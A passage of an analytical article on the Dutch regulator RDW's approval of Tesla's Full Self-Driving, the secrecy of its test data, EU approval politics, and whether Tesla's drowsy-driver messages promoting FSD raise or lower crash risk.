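RDW spent more than 18 months assessing FSD, including over 3,000 hours of its own tests on tracks and public roads. It also compared 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it. This avoids two weaknesses of Tesla's public statistics, which compare its cars with older ones and cover American roads. But the distance is too short to compare serious crashes. Tesla reports one major collision per roughly 8.5 million kilometres (5.3 million miles) driven with FSD in North America, so RDW would have expected none. The comparison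 must have relied mainly on milder events, and RDW has not published what they were.

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD installed had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW does not define a relevant incident. Even if the term covers every major collision and FSD was on for the whole distance, a true rate of one major collision per 8 million kilometres, about what Tesla reports in North America, could still produce this record. RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, which should help it notice problems sooner.

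Outsiders can't check RDW's conclusion because RDW won't release the test results or explain how it measured safety. Reuters obtained emails showing that Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. In April 2025, a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release one document, and withheld further information until the matter was settled. RDW says it decides for itself what counts as a trade secret and did not withhold anything at Tesla's request. Oliver Carsten, who led the British review of driver monitoring, told Reuters he saw no reason the test results couldn't be public.

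Some of the data may legitimately be secret, such as details of Tesla's software. But a competitor probably couldn't exploit the number of times that drivers failed to respond to a warning. Publishing such figures would let researchers test RDW's main argument, that strict monitoring makes up for the system's greater control over the car.

Tesla's own safety statistics, which it had given to European regulators, are also disputed. Sterling reports in *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* that the minister denied RDW had based its approval on them. Norway's road authority, which has seen some of the Dutch data, told drivers that Tesla's public figures make its cars look safer than those data do.

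Other governments have reached different conclusions about the driver's role. In July, France's transport minister refused to approve FSD in its current form, citing speeding and inadequate technology for keeping drivers attentive. Finland's transport agency found that the system often made safer decisions than a person, but questioned whether drivers could take over safely after a sudden mistake. Germany's transport minister supports rapid approval across the EU, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026).

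EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Italy's support in November brought the total to 12 countries, according to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ* (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote could take place on 15 December. Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission has confirmed the system needs safety-related changes before approval.

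### What a car should do about a drowsy driver

In September 2025, a hacker who examines Tesla's software found two new messages for people driving manually. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Now Recommends Sleepy Drivers Try FSD* reports that one offers help from Full Self-Driving (FSD) to a driver who is drifting in the lane, and the other reads "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD."

NHTSA objected to this feature in a 2025 letter to Tesla. Topka, who directs the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote that the feature might encourage overreliance and imply that FSD can operate safely without continuous supervision. Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver with hands on the wheel, and Topka asked whether the company still stood by that instruction. She also asked whether the feature was connected to public statements in August that an update would reduce the need for driver attention.

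Topka asked for an answer by 30 September 2025. Tesla does not appear to have answered publicly, though it may have done so privately. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla's response to a different NHTSA email that summer is entirely confidential. Munoz reports that when NHTSA had earlier complained that Tesla's social media posts conflicted with its instructions, Tesla replied that its manual and other materials stress the need for vigilance.

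In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to justify a post claiming that "a computer can never get sleepy" and should therefore make all driving decisions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Computers don't get sleepy, but FSD relies on a person to correct its mistakes, and that person can get sleepy. NHTSA also asked which activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on, and what evidence the company has about how quickly drivers can intervene.

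Raja Krishnamoorthi's office distinguishes between the two messages. An alert driver who briefly drifts out of the lane can still supervise FSD, but if the car detects drowsiness, there is reason to doubt that the driver can. The distinction is sensible, though repeated drifting can also be a sign of drowsiness.

Tesla's message has a reasonable defence. Many tired people will keep driving whatever the car tells them, and they may be less likely to crash if it stays in its lane. The danger is that others who would have stopped will carry on. For illustration, suppose that 30 of 100 drowsy drivers would stop without the message but only 10 would stop with it, and that everyone who continues after seeing it uses FSD. The message would then leave 90 people driving instead of 70. It would reduce the total number of crashes only if FSD cut a drowsy driver's risk by more than 22%:

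$$1-\frac{70}{90} \approx 0.22$$

Nobody has published either number for real drivers. FSD might reduce the risk by more than this, but in the Swedish motorway experiment, partial automation made tired drivers sleepier at night. The calculation also compares the message only with no message. A message that directed drivers to the nearest rest area might persuade more of them to stop without encouraging any to keep driving.

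Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* argues that a car that detects a driver nodding off should pull over and require hands on the wheel. This makes sense if the driver has stopped responding. A forced stop would be hard to justify for milder drowsiness, because many warnings would be false and a motorway shoulder is a dangerous place to wait. Stopping in the lane can be worse because it creates the same hazard as the stationary Honda in San Antonio.

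A more cautious design would base the car's response on how strong the evidence of impairment is. At the first signs of drowsiness, the car could suggest a place to stop and prevent hands-free driving from being turned on. If automation were already on, the car could shorten the time the driver is allowed to look away, but it should not suddenly return the steering to someone who may be asleep. If the driver stopped responding, the car could slow down, move off the road if its sensors and the traffic allowed, and call for help.
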